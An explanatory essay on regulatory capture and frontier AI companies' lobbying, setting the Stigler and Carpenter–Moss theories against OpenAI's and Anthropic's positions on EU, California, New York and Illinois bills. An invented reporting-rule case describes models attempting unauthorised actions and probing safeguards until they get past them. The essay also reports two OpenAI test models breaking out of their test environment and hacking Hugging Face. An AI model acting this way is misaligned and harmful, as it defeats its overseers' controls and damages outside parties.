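# Regulatory capture and AI: company lobbying, threats to leave markets, and public accountability

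## What is regulatory capture, and how does it differ from lobbying?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all of them American. Governments have begun to write rules about what these companies must test before they release a model, what they must tell the authorities, and who pays when something goes wrong. The companies take a large part in this process by publicly asking for regulation and employing people to argue over its terms. They stand to gain or lose a great deal from the result.

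Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. This definition follows Carpenter and Moss (2014) in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of studies mostly about US agencies. Critics have accused the regulators of railways, airlines, banks and oil rigs of being captured, and AI regulation is open to the same suspicion for several reasons. Frontier developers know how their models behave and what their internal tests have found, and officials learn most of this from them. Developers also have money to spend on persuasion, and there are so few of them that they can agree on a common position in one meeting, which the hundreds of millions of people affected cannot do. These advantages don't prove capture, because a rich, well-informed company can still lose an argument, or win one because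 it was right.

### Who makes the rules

In the United States, Congress passes federal statutes and each state legislature passes its own. Congress can override state law (preemption), or set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force (floor preemption). Statutes tend to lack detail, which federal agencies supply through rules that are legally binding on companies. Agencies developed standards for car emissions, clean water and workplace safety this way (Yackee, 2013, *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*). An agency typically publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from anyone, and then issues a final version.

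The European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposes legislation. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, amend the proposal and must both agree to it. The Commission then does much of the detailed work, and it supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI.

An industry can try to influence policy at any of these points. Carpenter and Moss intend their definition to cover both a legislature that writes an industry's wishes into law and an agency that applies a sound law weakly.

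### Lobbying and accountability

Lobbying is the direct attempt to influence legislators or officials. US federal law requires disclosure of only part of it. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act* (U.S. Senate text, current to April 2019) defines a "lobbying contact" as any spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about federal legislation, rules, programmes or nominations. It defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays for work that includes more than one such contact, and who spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Lobbyists or their employers have 45 days to register with Congress, according to GovInfo's *Registration of lobbyists*.

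The Act's definition of a lobbying contact excludes many ways of trying to influence policy, including speeches, published articles, testimony to a congressional committee, written comments on a draft rule, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. A chief executive could testify to the Senate, publish an essay in favour of licensing AI models and send an agency comments on a draft rule without making a lobbying contact. The exemptions are reasonable because most of what they cover is already public, but they make registered lobbying a poor measure of how much influence a company has sought.

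Lobbying is something a company does, and capture is one possible result. Lobbying often fails, and when it succeeds, it sometimes improves the rule. An industry can also capture a regulator with very little lobbying in the legal sense, if the officials already share its outlook. Yackee similarly argues that influence over an agency is necessary for capture but not sufficient, because capture requires control of the agency's decisions.

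Public accountability is a decision-maker's duty to explain and justify its conduct to the public or its representatives, who can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. This condenses a definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who built on earlier writers. Bovens calls the body that hears the explanation a "forum", which could be a parliament, a court or an audit office. Accountability requires more than transparency. A company that publishes a safety report is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific person or body can question it about the report and it can face consequences afterwards. Consultation is not enough either, because it gathers opinions before a decision, while accountability comes after.

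Bovens had public officials in mind, but the test applies well enough to companies. Capture damages the relationship from the forum's side, because the company still files its reports but the people with power over it have stopped asking hard questions.

### Stigler's theory

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic account of why regulation might serve the industries it regulates. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated regulation as a good that industries buy and politicians sell. Discussions of regulatory capture now almost always mention him, but he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

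Stigler began with the state's power to compel people, which it can use on an industry's behalf. An established industry will usually prefer favorable rules to cash, because cash attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The rules might keep newcomers out, hamper a substitute (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or fix prices. His main example was the quota on imported oil. By his figures, it cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well.

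The policy's benefits are concentrated, but its $5 billion cost is spread across roughly 200 million Americans, or about $25 each. Learning how oil quotas work takes time worth more than that, and a single vote is unlikely to change anything, so the ordinary voter sensibly stays ignorant.

Firms campaigning for a favourable law face a free-rider problem, because each firm benefits from the law whether or not it helped pay for the campaign. A small group of firms can overcome this problem more easily than a large one. In a hypothetical case, a rule is worth a total of $100 million to five companies and costs 100 million consumers $150 million. Each company gains $20 million, so any one of them would pay for a $5 million campaign alone. Each consumer loses only $1.50 and does nothing. If 5,000 companies shared the gain, each would get $20,000 and wait for somebody else to pay. ProMarket (2021)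 traces this argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why compact groups organise more easily than large ones. Stigler offered the link between concentration and lobbying power only as a plausible conjecture.

Politicians grant industries favours in exchange for the votes and resources their parties need. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while the people who each save a few dollars from the refusals do not organise to support the legislator. Stigler concluded that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

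Stigler's evidence was weaker than that claim suggests. His stronger evidence came from the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways ran mostly long hauls that trucks could not match, and where roads were good. These factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. Stigler also tried to predict when states began to license eleven occupations, including barbers and vets. He admitted that those results were "not robust", and more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant.

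Later readers have mostly kept Stigler's mechanism but dropped his claim that it holds "as a rule". A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a gentler version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can do good on balance and still favour big firms. For example, proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can bear the cost more easily than a small one. Applied to AI, this becomes the entrenchment argument, the claim that established companies want regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals more than it burdens them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law professor's case against new technology statutes, uses Stigler and Olson to predict that the largest technology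 companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them.

### A stricter test

Stigler thought one should deduce the purpose of a regulation from its effects: find who gained, and you have found who it was for. Carpenter and Moss regard this as the central mistake of the literature that followed him. Every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners always succeeds, and proves nothing about how they came to win. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

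- a model of the public interest, stated definitely enough that somebody could show it to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action and intent by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough that it plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Showing that a company had a motive does not meet this test, since every regulated company has one. Even seemingly conclusive evidence can fail it. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, soon to become US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more inclined it would be to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that railways captured their first federal regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out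 that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

They also separate degrees of capture by comparing the regulation with having none. Suppose a rule would bring the public a net benefit of 10 without industry influence. If influence cuts the benefit to 6, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If influence cuts it to minus 2, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off scrapping the rule or completely replacing both it and the agency. People who allege capture often go straight to recommending abolition, which makes sense only when capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter, at the end of the same volume, suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

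The test may miss real cases of capture because intent is hard to document. Carpenter and Moss accept this, but they think false alarms are currently the more common error. The public interest is even harder to establish. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) reviews two decades of US bank deregulation that ended in the crash of 2007–2008 and declines to call all of it capture. At the time, people could plausibly argue that freer banks would make credit cheaper, and a bad outcome does not prove that the decision was unreasonable when officials made it. This problem is acute in AI policy because experts disagree about how dangerous the models are and therefore about what a good rule would be.

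Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, gave interest groups that had taken part in 41 FDA rules and guidance documents the same definition of capture and asked whether the industry had captured the process. Groups in the same proceeding disagreed, and those that had not gotten their way were more likely to say yes, which is another reason to want a demanding standard.

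### Capture that weakens rules

The industries Stigler described wanted more regulation that would shut out competitors, but an industry can also use its influence to get less regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which organised firms make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. They think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this kind. It is also easier to organise, because lower costs benefit every firm in an industry, while an entry barrier may benefit only some.

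Regulatory capture can work through preemption, in which federal rules override state law. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, proposed to free those banks from a range of state laws. Kwak reports that it received more than 2,700 comments, and that the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The agency adjusted some details but kept the preemption. Whether that was capture depends on whether uniform national rules served borrowers.

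Where corrosive capture is strong, abolishing the rule would give the industry what it wants, so the remedy is a new and tougher framework. People who study AI worry most about this form. The 17 policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) were concerned mainly about capture that leaves AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others.

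### How an industry gets its way

Campaign money is the most familiar route. A company or its executives help fund a politician's campaign, or an opponent's, and the politician takes this into account when making decisions. The money can also affect agencies indirectly, because legislators sit on the committees that oversee them.

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it regulates. According to Kwak, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists from 2009 to mid-2010. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to treat it leniently. But these moves also bring expertise into government, and an agency that barred everyone with industry experience would have trouble hiring anybody who understood AI models.

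Officials can come to depend on industry information without any bad faith, because they can only weigh what reaches them and most of it comes from business. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites a study of 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001 in which business interests sent more than 57 percent of nearly 1,700 comments and public interest groups sent 6 percent. The study found that business comments changed final rules and other comments did not. On the Environmental Protection Agency's rules for toxic air emissions, business sent 81 percent of comments and public interest groups sent 4 percent. These findings show unequal participation and some unequal influence, but not that the changes were bad. Scheffler, in *Failure to Capture*, argues that the research gives little guidance on how far businesses get the outcomes they want. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry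 Influence*, adds that companies produce useful information because they hope to gain by it, so a regulator that shuts out their influence also loses some of that information.

A subtler form of influence is a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. It arises because officials lean towards people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak concedes that one can almost never prove that such sympathies decided a policy, because the official will also have a respectable argument for it. Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence that the industry set out to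 cultivate the sympathy.

The last route is industry-written standards. Legislators who lack technical knowledge may require "appropriate" testing and let a standards body or the companies themselves decide what is appropriate. The engineers who know enough to write the standard mostly work for the firms that must meet it. Yue et al. (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, a study of Manhattan's banks, argue that leading firms can also capture a body their industry created for common benefit and use it to their own advantage.

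### One rule, two stories

Regulatory capture and lobbying are hard to tell apart from outside, as an invented case shows. Congress orders an agency to collect reports of dangerous behaviour by AI models, so that the government learns of failures before they cause serious harm. The agency's draft rule requires developers to report, within three days, every attempt by a model to do something its operator had not authorised. In comments on the draft, five developers ask the agency to exclude attempts that their own automatic safeguards blocked. The final rule excludes them, which saves each company several million dollars a year.

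Suppose that records of blocked attempts are of no use to the agency. In a typical case, a model tries to open a file it has no permission for, the system refuses, and the model moves on. One developer counts 400,000 of these a week and attaches a sample to its request to exclude them. Agency staff check the sample against logs they obtained themselves and find nothing useful in it. University researchers with no stake in the matter ask for the same exclusion. In this case, the draft was wrong to include blocked attempts, and the industry was well placed to notice the error.

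Now suppose that blocked attempts are warnings. The developers' engineers watch them closely, because a model that keeps probing a safeguard often gets past it a few weeks later. The companies leave this out of their comments, cite the figure of 400,000 and emphasize the burden. A policy manager at one company writes in a memo that the exclusion will keep embarrassing reports away from people who might sue. The agency can't check the companies' account, and it accepts the figure.

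The final rule is word for word the same in both stories. Most of what a journalist would find first is also the same: the industry asked for the change, got it and saved money. If the official in charge used to work for one of the companies, that would look equally bad in both.

Carpenter and Moss's test separates them. Congress intended the rule to give early warning, so one can measure each version against that purpose. One could take fifty past failures that became serious and count how many each version would have brought to the agency in time. If the draft would have caught 40 and the final rule 39, the exclusion removed noise, but if the final rule would have caught only 15, policy has moved away from its purpose. The best evidence of intent is the memo, together with proof that the companies knew what blocked attempts meant when they wrote their comments. The agency could also easily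 test intent by offering a compromise, such as a monthly count of blocked attempts with details only when the count jumps. Companies that object mainly to the burden should accept this, so those that fight it as hard as they fought the full reports are probably protecting something else.

Even the story with the memo shows only one rule being distorted. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, an industry must direct regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", so an investigator would have to look for a pattern. The capture would also be weak, because 15 early warnings are better than none, unless the federal rule preempted state laws that would have caught all 40. Such memos seldom become public except through lawsuits, leaks or subpoenas, so in most real disputes outsiders have to judge a company's intent from the comments it filed, the compromises it refused and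 what it demonstrably knew at the time.

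## How do frontier developers' public statements on regulation compare with their lobbying?

Frontier developers have written many letters to legislators about AI bills, and enough are public to compare with the companies' speeches and testimony. Nearly all of the companies say they want safety rules, but their positions on actual bills have ranged from endorsement to opposition. OpenAI has taken both positions at different times.

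### Altman's testimony and the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that governments had to step in to limit the dangers of ever more capable AI. He proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether independent labs should test models and publish scorecards. Altman called this "a great idea" and said independent audits were very important, according to Tech Policy Press's *Transcript*.

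Licensing is among the strictest forms of regulation because a company needs permission before it acts. None of the state bills that OpenAI later argued over required such permission.

At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. OpenAI had been arguing in Brussels for something much closer to Montgomery's position than to Altman's. The TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. TIME obtained the paper and official records of meetings through freedom of information requests.

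The draft AI Act imposed strict transparency, traceability and human oversight requirements on "high-risk" systems. Legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, though it conceded that people could use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest requirements should fall on whoever applies a model to a risky task.

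OpenAI made four main requests, and it got most of what it wanted:

- **General-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default.** The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped the earlier wording and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. The Act adopted in 2024 keeps general-purpose models in a separate chapter, though it adds testing, incident-reporting and security duties for the most powerful ones.
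- **Legislators should scrap an amendment on deceptive content.** It would have made a system high-risk if its output could pass for the authentic work of a human. OpenAI thought labelling rules were enough. The amendment appears in neither text, and the final Act relies on labelling.
- **Minor uses in education and hiring should be exempt.** OpenAI's examples were drafting job descriptions and drafting exam questions for a human to check. Parliament added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision, and a version of it survives in the final Act.
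- **Developers should be able to make urgent safety updates without a new official assessment.** The final Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system in a way it had not planned in advance, so OpenAI got at most part of this.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." She is right about the outcome, but that doesn't show that OpenAI caused it. Two much larger companies wanted the same thing, and a legislator could reasonably doubt that a text generator belongs in the same category as software that screens job applicants.

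OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT, so it did not take the two positions at the same time. The positions are also compatible, since Altman wanted licences for the most powerful systems and GPT-3 was no longer one of them by 2023. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

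Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made the more damaging criticism that although the white paper described OpenAI's safety measures at length and called them "industry-leading", OpenAI resisted the suggestion that the law should require them. An EU official who knew about a June 2022 meeting with OpenAI staff recalled that the staff worried about overregulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

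### SB 1047

In 2024, California's SB 1047 gave the companies a specific bill to support or oppose. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. Under the version before the legislature that July, a new state agency would have issued guidance on these plans, and the state could have sued a developer whose plan fell short, even if no harm had occurred.

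| Company | What it said or did in favour of safety rules | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported the bill's focus on safe development | Opposed it and asked for federal rules |
| Anthropic | Said companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk | Offered support if amended, then said benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
| Google | Had published its own safety framework | Opposed it unless amended |
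| Meta | Said it shared the goal of safe development | Expressed "significant concerns" |
| Microsoft | Said it preferred a national law | Officially neutral |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, said AI needs regulation like any risky technology | Musk supported it |

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a state committee analysis that describes Google's position. A lobbyist described Microsoft's position to The Nation (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Musk called his endorsement a "tough call".

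In letters written on 21 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether California should wait for Congress. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the company's opposition (OpenAI, 2024). He supported the aim of safe development but argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Governor Gavin Newsom that such risks might in theory be best handled federally. But he was concerned that Congress would not act in time, since serious misuse could be possible within one to three years (Anthropic, 2024).

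Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly true. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but he objected to them because they were at the state level. He offered no amendment that would have won OpenAI's support. He did list three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed: one backing the government's new AI Safety Institute, one widening access to research resources and one funding AI education. As he described them, none would have imposed requirements on frontier developers.

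In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood and listed the changes it wanted. Under its proposal, developers would still have to publish a safety plan, but they would decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, or lied about it. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the developer was liable. Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed agency, narrow the protections for whistleblowers and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

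These changes would have made the bill considerably easier to comply with. Anthropic argued for them on the grounds that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product, and it thought a state agency with no experience of building models might well enforce the wrong measures. Liability, in its view, would give companies a reason to find the right ones. But a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims, and the prospect of being sued does little to deter a company that thinks catastrophe unlikely.

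The legislature adopted roughly half of what Anthropic wanted. It removed the agency and limited enforcement before harm occurs, but it kept the shorter reporting deadline and the broader whistleblower protections, and added mandatory audits. In his August letter, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this". According to Fortune, the company declined to formally support or oppose the final version.

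Meta's deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, wrote that the California bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta lets other companies download and modify its Llama models, so it would have found it unusually hard to control what people did with them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, answered in GovTech that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public without good justification should take responsibility for the consequences.

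A company's trade association can take a different position from the company itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill, as The Nation noted, while Anthropic was trying to amend it. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led another coalition, which wrote to Newsom that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical" but asked him to veto the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

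### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts, and Wiener used it to write a lighter bill, SB 53, which requires transparency instead of imposing the liability proposed in SB 1047. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The bill met several of the industry's objections from the year before, including Meta's complaint about missing standards, because each company writes its own framework.

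Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported that companies were still lobbying, but had changed their complaints to suit the new bill and were mostly making them in Wiener's office rather than in public. The report is harder to weigh than a signed letter because it does not show which company asked for what.

OpenAI published a letter during the debate, written by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), suggested that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed either the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The week before, OpenAI had announced that it would sign the EU code, and it was already committed to working with the relevant federal agency. Under the proposal,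 OpenAI could have met California's requirements by doing what it had already promised to do elsewhere.

There was a reasonable case for recognising the EU code, because it contains similar duties and companies would not have to prove the same thing twice. A federal agreement was a much weaker substitute, because OpenAI had committed to evaluations of national security capabilities. Those would not by themselves give Californians a published safety framework or protect an employee who reported that the company had broken it.

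On 8 September 2025 Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53. It still preferred federal rules, but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The bill contained much of what Anthropic had sought in 2024, including a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic also acknowledged that the requirements would "formalize practices" it and other frontier developers already followed. The bill therefore required little immediate change from Anthropic, although it would stop the company from quietly dropping those practices later.

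Newsom signed SB 53 that month. OpenAI did not support the bill until after he signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it while repeating that they wanted a federal law. OpenAI has since counted both laws among those it "supported". In April 2026, a company spokesperson went further and cited its collaboration with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks. That account is generous to OpenAI in California's case, because the company had asked for an alternative way to comply and withheld its support until the governor signed.

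### The Illinois bills

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that this protection extended to cases in which AI helped someone create or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer would have lost the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published a safety plan.

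SB 3444 gave developers the most protection in the worst cases. Suppose a developer publishes a plan, carelessly skips one of its tests and releases a model that helps a terrorist kill 200 people. The victims' families would probably have no claim under the bill, because carelessness is less than recklessness. If the same mistake killed ten people, the bill's liability shield would not apply, and ordinary law would decide whether the developer was liable.

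Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible", because companies would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. OpenAI replied that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A company can reasonably argue for limiting liability, since nobody can insure against an unlimited loss, but such limits usually come with strict safety duties, whereas SB 3444 had no means of enforcing the safety plan.

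Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, said the bill would give companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required public plans for safety and child protection, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

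The bill Illinois enacted, SB 315, resembles the California and New York laws but adds mandatory independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in any state. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 after a unanimous House vote and a nearly unanimous Senate vote (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members have included Google and Meta, had testified that the audit requirement was "critically flawed" because neither companies nor auditors could interpret its terms.

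Altman praised independent audits in 2023. OpenAI opposed a bill containing them in 2024, though on other grounds, and later supported SB 315, which also included audits.

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

By then, OpenAI had settled on a strategy it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass matching laws that Congress eventually turns into a national standard. Calvin said it seemed "kinda like normal federalism" to him. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised the three state laws but warned against "policy creep" beyond their common elements. Lehane wrote that states should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks.

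Later that month, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, as SB 53 did not require it to. On 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to improve security throughout development.

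OpenAI asked California for a new legal duty before any legislature had imposed one. The company said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). However, it wanted the law to cover a fairly narrow set of incidents, those involving conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that sabotaged its own developer's research, for example, might not be covered.

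The request also came in the last days of the legislative session. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced support for four other California bills. They covered independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA, and all four had already passed the legislature. The amendment to SB 53 was not among them. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

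Anthropic's position changed less. It has supported state transparency laws since 2025, still prefers federal legislation, and in 2026 opposed the liability shield. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, a narrower commitment than Musk's support for SB 1047 might have suggested. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published proposals that Lehane welcomed as a contribution to an international framework.

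### Why the statements and the lobbying differ

A company might call for rules and then resist them because it was insincere, supported the idea but not the drafting, wanted one national law, or changed its mind. It would behave differently in each case, so the episodes provide some evidence of which explanation is right.

OpenAI's explanation in 2024 was that it preferred a national law. That preference is probably real, since complying with fifty different laws would be expensive for any company, but it does not explain much of what OpenAI did. In May 2025 Altman testified again to the Senate, part of the legislature that OpenAI said should regulate, and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier. A preference for national law is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position in Illinois.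 Kwon had argued that states should not regulate chemical, biological and nuclear risks, yet OpenAI then supported an Illinois bill that dealt with exactly those risks when the bill limited its liability.

OpenAI responds that it will work with states for as long as Congress fails to act, and that state laws can inform a national one. That policy is sensible and is also why Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI could have adopted the policy in 2024. Microsoft also preferred a national law but stayed neutral on SB 1047, which shows that a company can want Congress to act without opposing a state that acts first.

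Anthropic fits the second explanation, objections to drafting, better than any other company. It named its objections, said what it would accept, became more favourable to SB 1047 after the legislature made some of the changes it wanted, and endorsed the next bill once most of the disputed provisions had gone. A clever lobbyist could also behave this way, getting the expensive provisions removed and then taking credit for supporting the rest. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is evidence against that reading, because the bill's shield would have protected Anthropic as much as OpenAI. But the evidence is weak, since experts thought the bill unlikely to pass and opposing it made a rival look bad.

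Google and Meta also raised specific objections to SB 1047, some of them reasonable. But if the industry had objected mainly to that bill's drafting, SB 53 should have quieted its opposition, and according to Transformer it did not. This evidence concerns the industry as a whole, so applying it to either company may be unfair.

The case for insincerity is strongest against OpenAI between 2022 and early 2026. The company tended to intervene early when it wanted to reduce its burdens, as it did with the EU white paper, the 2025 letter to Newsom and SB 3444. It supported SB 53 only after the text was final and could no longer be changed. A company that wanted strong rules would have done more while the text was still open. But this doesn't prove that Altman was lying in 2023. Congress never voted on a licensing bill, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would have supported one. Altman may have meant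 what he said about systems much more powerful than those of the time, while his colleagues did the routine work of keeping the company's costs down.

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI changed its mind as the stakes rose, which is how the company now explains its conduct. This fits the second half of 2026 well. In July Lehane was warning states not to go beyond the core of their existing laws, but by September he was endorsing four more bills, after an incident showed that a model can do serious damage before its release. The explanation fits poorly with the period from 2023 to 2025, when models became far more capable but OpenAI's public position moved from licensing towards lighter rules. Concern about risk cannot explain that shift. The change of administration in Washington might, because it made strict regulation much less popular there.

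The 2026 shift could reflect concern for reputation as easily as conviction. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing failure, and calling for tougher rules was one way to respond. The Next Web quotes Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, as writing that companies "can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws. Calvin found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed its new call for tougher rules because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

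A federal bill would be a better test than any of these episodes, because OpenAI could not object that the wrong government was acting. Lehane has said that he wants mandatory national safety standards with a mechanism for pausing development, and expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He has also said that a national law is likely in early 2027, when a new Congress takes office. If a serious bill appears, the changes OpenAI seeks while it can still be amended will be the most informative evidence.

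## Do calls for AI regulation serve the companies that make them?

The entrenchment argument, that established AI companies want regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more, has four steps:

1. Complying with an AI law costs a small company about as much as a large one.
2. The same cost therefore takes a bigger share of the small company's money.
3. Established companies know this.
4. They ask for regulation because of it.

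If complying with a regulation costs every company the same amount, it takes a larger share of a smaller company's resources, and a company with a large policy team can certainly work this out. Whether the costs are equal depends on how legislators write the law. The hardest claim to establish is that companies call for regulation to gain this advantage, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also ask for rules.

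### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how people with selfish motives and people with sincere ones can support the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups did not need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had profits they could spend supporting it.

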